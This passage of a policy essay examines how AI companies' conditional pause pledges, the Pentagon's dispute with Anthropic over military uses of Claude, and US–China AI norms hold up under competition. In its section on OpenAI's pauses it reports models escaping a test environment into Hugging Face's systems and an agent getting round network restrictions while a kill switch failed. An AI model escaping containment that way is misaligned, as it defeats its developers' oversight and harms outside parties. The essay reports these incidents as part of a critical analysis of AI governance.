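OpenAI reasoned that a reckless rival would raise the risk to everyone and limit what its own safeguards could achieve. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause from critics including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

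The first condition is the weakest because it gets easier to meet as the situation gets worse. Once one dangerous system is widely available, a second adds less to the total risk. The third condition sets a low minimum, since OpenAI's safeguards need only be stronger than the rival's. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99 of every 100 attempts at misuse and the rival's stopped 10, OpenAI could weaken its own until they stopped only 11 and still meet the condition.

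### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry in the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The strictest standards are now among the recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. In the appendix, a "highly capable" model is roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

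| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own safety measures match theirs |
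| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also said in its announcement that tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that even a long laboratory trial on biological risks had given ambiguous results. It added that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that some of the safeguards future models would need, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to build.

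These are serious reasons, but Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, pausing while others raced ahead, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise in advance, much as the Baltic states left the landmine treaty while still at peace.

An Anthropic board member defended the more flexible approach as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who expected the Sirens to tempt him and had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards them. A company that expects competitive pressure has the same reason to bind itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises worthless.

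Anthropic had been loosening details of its policy for some time. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the people those safeguards had to stop. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the most likely route to harm. That may be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet just as it began to apply. Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy between April and the end of May 2026, according to its website.

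### Google DeepMind and the July 2026 review

Google DeepMind's framework was looser from the start. If a model neared a dangerous threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or take other precautions. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. It reasoned that safeguards would make society safer only if all the relevant developers had them.

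In July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence that the institute's staff had gathered. They concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, quotes Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering, as saying that Google DeepMind and Meta had voided theirs entirely. No company got an overall grade above Anthropic's C+. For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-.

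The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development, and its grades depend on the reviewers' judgement. But its claim about the pledges is broadly right, and readers can check it against the companies' documents. The claim does leave out some differences between the companies. Nong told Krishan that Anthropic would now consider pausing only if its competitors did, but Anthropic also promised to delay if it were clearly in the lead. Google DeepMind's original pledge was weaker, since it let the company take other precautions instead of pausing.

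### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that it had put its largest planned training run on hold.

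OpenAI reported that the pause caused long delays to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

It is less clear that OpenAI was following its own framework, which required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Some Astra training continued under stricter security, and OpenAI said it paused because it needed better monitoring and containment, without citing the halt rule. The company decides both when a halt begins and which safeguards are enough to end it. It had launched Astra by 11 September, and demand was so heavy that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue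 AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

The second pause followed another escape on 20 September, when an agent working on a search task got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models until 1 October and abandoned the affected run, while ChatGPT stayed online.

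OpenAI then made some of these precautions permanent. It reported in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also requires a review before staff can use a research model, and another before release.

These pauses are the best evidence that companies sometimes hold back despite competition. They were short, and they came after OpenAI's models had harmed another company, so fear of further damage may explain them as well as a commitment to restraint does. But OpenAI paused without waiting for its rivals to do the same. The kind of trigger probably mattered too. Everyone can recognize an escape, as they can a gas attack, but Anthropic found that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. A company can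 argue about a threshold for months, as officials did about the boundary of torture.

### Rival chiefs call for a slower pace

Early in September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the threat AI posed to humanity. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on Saturday 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies should pace the development of advanced models. Within nine hours it had been endorsed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

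Amodei again set a condition about rivals, writing that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead.

His most concrete proposal was to give outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops inside the companies, so they could check safety practices continuously. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would follow. Altman had also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

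In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that evaluators cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves. She wanted rules that would force companies to fix the problems evaluators find. The White House preferred voluntary measures, and in late September leading companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reported that investors and founders in San Francisco were delighted with his approach.

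Outside evaluation does not by itself limit how fast companies train new models. By late November, OpenAI and Anthropic had both released stronger models than those they were selling when their leaders called for a slower pace.

### Were the pledges ever internalized?

The companies' leaders probably never internalized the pledges. In Kutz's terms, an internalized pledge would work as a filter, so nobody would consider training a model without the required safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic did build the safeguards its policy called for, but it described the cost as reasonable, and it rewrote the policy before reaching levels where compliance might have been very expensive.

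The rewritten policy also shows Kutz's second sign of decay, the shift from absolute rules to weighing. Anthropic now publishes regular reports on whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The thresholds fixed in 2023 were meant to settle part of that question before money was at stake, although some weighing is unavoidable because no powerful model is free of risk.

Employees are more likely than their companies to have internalized the norm of holding back. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for the "tools" to slow down, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026). This is a weaker step than refusing to work without those tools, but it suggests that some employees take the original promise more seriously than their companies do, judging by current policies.

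These employees have some formal protection. Anthropic lets staff report violations of its policy anonymously, promises not to retaliate, and does not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI also lets any employee report violations. But at both companies the final decisions rest with executives. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group, subject to oversight by a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the risk reports and propose policy changes, which the board then approves.

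Alberto Mora could appeal to the law when he challenged the interrogation techniques Rumsfeld had approved, but an AI safety researcher can usually point only to a company policy, which the company can change. Researchers can resign, and the September resignation helped start a public debate. But a resignation also removes someone who was likely to object, as the FBI's withdrawal of its agents from Abu Zubaydah's prison did.

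### Honest condition or built-in exit

A promise that depends on what rivals do can still hold. The ban on poison gas held in Europe even though many governments had reserved the right to retaliate. But retaliation would have hurt the country that used gas first, whereas if OpenAI lowers its safeguards because a rival has none, the extra risk falls mostly on outsiders. Soldiers also notice a gas attack, while a company can only partly see what safeguards its rivals use.

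The burden of proof therefore matters, and OpenAI's clause is better than Anthropic's on this point. OpenAI must keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival lacks them, so they stay in place when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has clear evidence of its own lead or strong evidence that its competitors are being careful, so it may go ahead if it is unsure. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

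Anthropic was honest about the change, which it announced and explained before any crisis forced it to choose. But the new policy comes close to having a built-in exit clause, which weakens it as a restraint. It is also easier to leave than most treaties, which require months of notice. Anthropic can change its policy without advance notice, as long as it publishes the new version by the day it takes effect.

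OpenAI's clause is closer to a genuine escape clause, but OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met. The outside evaluators that both companies promised in September could inform that judgment if they were allowed to share their findings, because each company could then learn whether its rivals' safeguards are real.

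## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI

Anthropic rewrote its pledge to pause training before anyone forced it to, but it resisted pressure for much longer over the military uses of Claude, its AI model. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system would choose and attack targets without a human deciding. In February 2026 the Trump administration blacklisted the company. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the Pentagon had good reason to call Anthropic a security risk.

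### Company limits and Pentagon policy before 2026

Other AI companies had already loosened their limits on military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025 it dropped both promises. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and a colleague wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

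OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words without announcing it. The government had not threatened OpenAI to force the change. The company kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people, and said it wanted to do work such as cybersecurity for the Pentagon's research agency. By that December it was working with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones.

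The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Senior officials must review many of them before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive those reviews in cases of urgent military need. A supplier that asks the Pentagon only to follow the law and its own policy has therefore not ruled out autonomous weapons.

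### From contract to blacklist

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for this work to allow foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive hacking, but it kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave the company a top secret clearance with those limits in place.

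In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February, the day the company published its weaker pledge on pausing. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

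Hegseth made two threats that are hard to reconcile. He said he might label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without limits, which would treat Claude as essential to national security.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred companies that do business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The government had never applied the label to an American company, according to NTD's *Federal Judge Blocks Pentagon’s Designation of Anthropic as Supply-Chain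 Risk*.

Negotiations continued anyway. On 2 March Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the memo that justified the label, calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Two days later he emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the blacklisting. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using the models to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. It said the rules in force at signing would continue to apply even if the government later changed them. Amodei told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater".

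That was harsh, because freezing the rules does protect them from being weakened later. But the rules OpenAI froze include Directive 3000.09, which lets the Pentagon build autonomous weapons after a review. Anthropic had refused outright to allow that use of Claude.

### Who should set the limits?

The best argument for the government is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the laws of war, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. If every supplier set its own limits, the rules for a military operation would depend on whose software a unit was using. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. It objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

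Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had offered to consider exceptions to their limits, but only if the Pentagon called the company in real time to ask for one. A commander under missile attack could not wait for that. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in military decisions.

Anthropic's best argument about autonomous weapons is that a manufacturer knows how its product fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that he was not second-guessing how the military ran its operations. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that Congress wrote existing law before AI could analyse so much information about Americans. A use could therefore be lawful merely because nobody had thought to forbid it.

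The history of the torture memos supports Anthropic's side of the dispute. In practice, "any lawful use" means any use the government's lawyers approve, and the Office of Legal Counsel approved waterboarding. The office's opinion on the boat strikes is still secret, so a supplier relying on it could not read it.

The government is right that a company should not direct military operations. That is a reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch, but it does not justify forbidding an aircraft manufacturer to use Claude to answer customers' emails. Anthropic's position also has a weakness, because the company can relax its limits as freely as it set them, as it did with its pledge to pause, and the public has no vote on that either.

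### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two separate laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| | Defence procurement law, first passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the label for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the label |
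| Main ruling | 27 August: the label was unlawful | 25 September: the label was lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

In San Francisco, Lin found that the administration had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fall under the 2010 law, which defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system.

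Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and the government produced no evidence otherwise. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model before delivering it, but they also said this risk existed regardless of what the contract allowed. If so, Anthropic could not have removed the risk by accepting Hegseth's terms, and his ultimatum made little sense as a security measure.

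The judges in Washington deferred much more to the government. In April they refused to suspend the label, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

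The two courts disagreed about the danger, but their rulings can both be in effect. The appeals court upheld limits on the military's own use of Claude and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Lin struck down much broader measures, including Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's boycott, and said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

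Neither ruling is necessarily final. Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government would probably appeal against Lin's decision. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the other case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's own ban on Claude was still in force going into December 2026.

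### Claude, Maven and the Minab school

The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after the blacklisting, but American forces could keep using Claude during the phase-out period. Project Maven, which Google had abandoned in 2018, had by then become a targeting system run by the software company Palantir. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Next Web reported that the system was running Claude at the time.

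One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. American officials quoted in the press have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

The military has confirmed that it used AI tools in the war and says that humans made the final decisions, Fox News reported. The public does not know whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether Claude processed any information about it, or how carefully anyone checked the target before approving the strike. If the intelligence was out of date, officers working without AI could have made the same mistake, but AI may have made it more likely by producing targets faster than people could check them. A thousand targets in a day is about one every minute and a half,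 though many people were presumably working at once, and planners had probably chosen some targets before the war. The records of what Maven displayed and how long officers spent on each target could answer many of these questions.

Amodei said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. According to the court record, Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude to do, and its two limits were only contract terms, with no technical means of enforcement. Anthropic would probably not have learned of a violation unless somebody told it.

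Using Claude in Maven did not necessarily break either limit. Anthropic had refused to let Claude kill without a human decision, but its limits did not prevent Claude from helping a human choose whom to kill. The Pentagon's directive has a similar gap, because it covers weapons but not the software that recommends targets to the people who fire them. A rule against full autonomy does little to protect civilians if the person in charge approves whatever the system suggests.

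### Publicity, courts and replacement

Anthropic kept its limits even though it expected the blacklisting to cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Amodei had argued for the limits in an essay, an interview and a public statement, and Michael complained in his memo about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". That complaint became some of Lin's best evidence that the government was retaliating against free speech. Anthropic's First Amendment claim would have been much weaker if it had refused quietly.

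Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did former heads of the armed services and 149 former judges. The court's docket lists only one brief supporting the Pentagon, from a lawyer at AFPI. By Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's measures, these are strong third-party reactions. But while some OpenAI employees were defending Anthropic, OpenAI itself had signed a contract with the Pentagon and was replacing Anthropic there.

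The courts protected Anthropic's right to argue for its limits, but could not make the Pentagon observe them. Those limits bound only the users of Claude, whereas the military lawyers who objected to harsh interrogation after 2001 were defending laws that bound the whole government. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in September the Pentagon expected to have moved all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Similarly, the Maven programme continued with other suppliers after Google withdrew in 2018.

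Replacing Claude took the Pentagon more than six months, and the rest of the government did not want to give up Anthropic's best work. In April 2026 the company announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Within weeks White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on it, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had reportedly begun to use it. A company with a clearly better model can refuse some requests and remain in demand. But this advantage lasts only while its rivals are behind, so a company that relies on it has a strong reason not to slow down.

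## How AI norms between states would fare in a race or crisis

Governments, like AI companies, fear that they will lose their lead if they show restraint. They have still agreed on a few limits for AI, but most of these are only statements by leaders, and the detailed laws do not cover the armed forces.

### What governments have agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's summary of the meeting included the same point. Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

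Neither government defined human control. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of incoming missiles would still be in control by most definitions. A breach would also be hard to detect, because no outsider can tell how much of a launch decision a government has handed to software.

Donald Trump and Xi went a little further in Washington in September 2026, agreeing to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models. But officials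 had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Russia joined the talks that autumn. Negotiators from the three countries discussed a mutual commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals, according to a South China Morning Post report summarized in The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026). They chose the subject partly because Ukraine and North Korea had proved too contentious. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date. Zhao and Sun's list of points from the declaration, in *China, Russia, US hold groundbreaking summit in South China's Shenzhen* (2026), does not include AI.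 Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The next day Bessent announced a separate understanding between Trump and Xi. He first said that humans should always be involved in any military decision AI makes, then that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second version is much weaker, because a single air strike is probably not a major military action, even if an army carries out a thousand of them in a day. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

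The main agreement inside the United States is the accord that six companies signed with Trump on 29 September. The companies accepted internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The promises cover the companies' behavior, so they do not limit what the government does with AI.

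European law is stricter but has the same gap. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights is a binding treaty, but it excludes national defence. It also does not require members to apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law. The European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government that felt threatened would not need to derogate from either text to use AI in war.

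### Falling behind as the catastrophe

The argument for dropping restraint starts from the prediction that AI will soon do most AI research. The first country to reach that point would pull further ahead each month, until it could disarm or dominate its rivals. If that country were hostile, the others might never recover. Falling behind would then be the catastrophe, and any safeguard that slowed a country's research would make it more likely.

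Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times in May 2025 that he worried Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI if the United States paused and China did not. Bessent argued in November 2026 that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more cautious, writing in January 2025 that controls on chip exports could give the United States and its allies a lasting lead. He has since said that democracies could use some of that lead to slow down.

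Opponents accept much of this reasoning. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race defeats its own purpose, because if advanced AI gives its owner a decisive advantage, a rival that sees itself losing has a strong reason to attack first. Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang similarly predict in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object for a different reason in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect that nobody could control such a system, so it would not matter who built it first.

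Any country can use the race argument, because it doesn't depend on who makes it. Chinese officials who hear Vance and Bessent have reason to think that Washington wants a permanent advantage. If they speed up in response, they confirm American fears. Opponents of the race can claim an emergency too. Yudkowsky would have governments bomb a data centre that broke an international ban, because he thinks the data centre could kill everyone. Both sides therefore share the problem of supreme emergency, that those who declare the emergency also decide what it permits.

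The weakest premise is that a lead would be decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years but could not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. AI might be different because it could speed up its own development, but nobody knows whether a lead of several months would be enough to disarm a nuclear power.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the race as *n* teams competing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a skill level *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so greater safety slows a team down. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

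A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, a team does not mind who wins. At *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, which is the most extreme form of the race argument.

How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know:

- If nobody knows any team's skill, including its own, every team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), or 1 if that is smaller.
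- If each team knows only its own skill, it chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), again up to 1.
- If everyone knows everything, the most skilled team wins with *s* = *Δ*/*e*, up to 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team.

When *μ* = 1, two fully hostile teams that know nothing each choose a safety level of 0.5. If one team cut its level to 0.49, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to about 51 percent, but its chance of avoiding disaster if it won would fall from 50 to 49 percent. Its chance of winning safely would stay at about 25 percent, so it has no reason to change its level. The table gives the chance of disaster for other cases with *μ* = 1.

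| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any skill (%) | Each knows its own (%) | All know everyone's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50 | 68 | 61 |
| 4 | 1 | 75 | 80 | 80 |

More teams and more hostility both raise the risk. The risk is lowest when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak will cut safety to stay in contention. If teams that know their own skill also learn their rivals', the risk falls somewhat in the table when hostility is moderate, but it can rise when skill matters more. With *μ* = 2 and two fully hostile teams, the risk is 33 percent if each knows only its own skill and 42 percent if each also knows the other's.

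The teams in the model learn about one another's skill but never about one another's safety, so the model is a weak argument against inspections. They also cannot make agreements or punish a team that breaks one. The model has only one race and one winner, so nobody can catch up later, sabotage a rival or build a reputation for restraint. It treats safety only as a disadvantage in the race, although an AI model that escapes its developer's control can also delay the developer, as OpenAI found in 2026. The teams also all agree on how dangerous their work is. In practice the most optimistic team would take the most risk, so the real situation is worse than the model in that respect.

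The model's most useful result is that, with two teams that know nothing, halving hostility (*e*) from 1 to 0.5 removes the risk entirely. Governments can rarely reduce the number of their rivals, but they can influence how much each fears the other's victory, for example by promising to share the benefits of AI. Such a promise would have to be credible, and the model does not cover how to make it so.

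### A slow race

If American and Chinese developers stay within a few months of each other for several years, with no war or dramatic breakthrough, reinterpretation is the most likely way for the norms to erode. Without renouncing human control, officials in either government could decide that fewer and fewer actions counted as "major", or that approving a list of a hundred targets was enough human involvement. The AI companies could keep publishing safety frameworks while lowering the standards in them.

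A secret breach would be less tempting and open exit would be unnecessary, because there are few binding rules to break. The September accord is not legally binding, and a company could stop honouring it without formally withdrawing.

A rival would see only part of this. Satellites can photograph data centres and their power lines, and trade records and spies can give some idea of how many chips a country has. But the same chips can serve customers, train a new model or run one that only the developer's staff use. Outsiders learned of OpenAI's finding about Astra's hacking ability only because the company chose to announce it, eleven days later. A government laboratory might never announce such a finding.

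A rival could therefore see how fast the other side was building but not how careful it was. It would probably assume the worst, like the KGB officer who told Ken Alibek that the Americans were surely making germ weapons too. Both governments could reduce this suspicion by publishing how long officers spend on each target that AI proposes and how often they reject one. Those figures would also show any erosion of the norms before anyone had to admit to it. Neither government publishes them now, and each would worry that doing so would reveal how its forces fight.

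### A sudden crisis

Suppose China blockades Taiwan, and power failures spread across several American states. Analysts suspect a cyberattack by AI agents but cannot tell who sent them. Officials have hours to respond, and the attacking software adapts within minutes. A secret breach is most likely in this case, because leaders would have no time to rewrite a policy and announcing the change would alert the enemy. They could let defensive AI strike back at foreign networks without waiting for approval, or restart a training run they had paused for safety reasons, and have lawyers justify the decision later.

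The other side could not tell from a counterattack's effects whether a general had ordered it or a program had launched it. The attack might not even be deliberate. If OpenAI's models had broken into a Chinese ministry during a blockade, instead of into Hugging Face, Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether the break-in was an accident.

The new alert channel could help most here, since an early warning that a model had escaped might prevent retaliation. But the government sending the warning first has to know about the escape, and the company responsible may need time to understand what happened. The government receiving the warning has to believe it, even though an attacker would have good reason to send the same message. Staff who had exchanged warnings about minor incidents in calmer times would have a better chance of being believed.

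Human control of nuclear weapons would probably hold better than the other limits. A machine's mistake could destroy a leader's own country, so leaders have a selfish reason to keep the decision to use these weapons for themselves, as American presidents since Truman largely have. The greater danger is that AI would shape the warning a leader receives, so two governments could both keep the 2024 promise of human control and still start a war over a false alarm.

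### Leaving an AI treaty

Researchers have begun to draft agreements that governments have not made. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt work on AI more capable than humans. Their treaty would ban training that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, about a twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Countries would have to keep most advanced chips in monitored facilities and accept inspections.

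Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, a country could leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests, a condition taken from the 1963 test ban. During that year it would have to help inspectors confirm that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. Other members could still act against it, with sabotage or force if necessary.

Keeping a treaty's prohibitions binding on a country after it leaves closes the loophole that North Korea exploited in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Otherwise a country could build data centres for permitted purposes and switch them to forbidden ones on the day it left. But this leaves little of the right to exit, which governments use as insurance, and many would refuse to join on these terms. The Council of Europe's convention has the opposite weakness, since a member can leave for any reason on about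 three months' notice.

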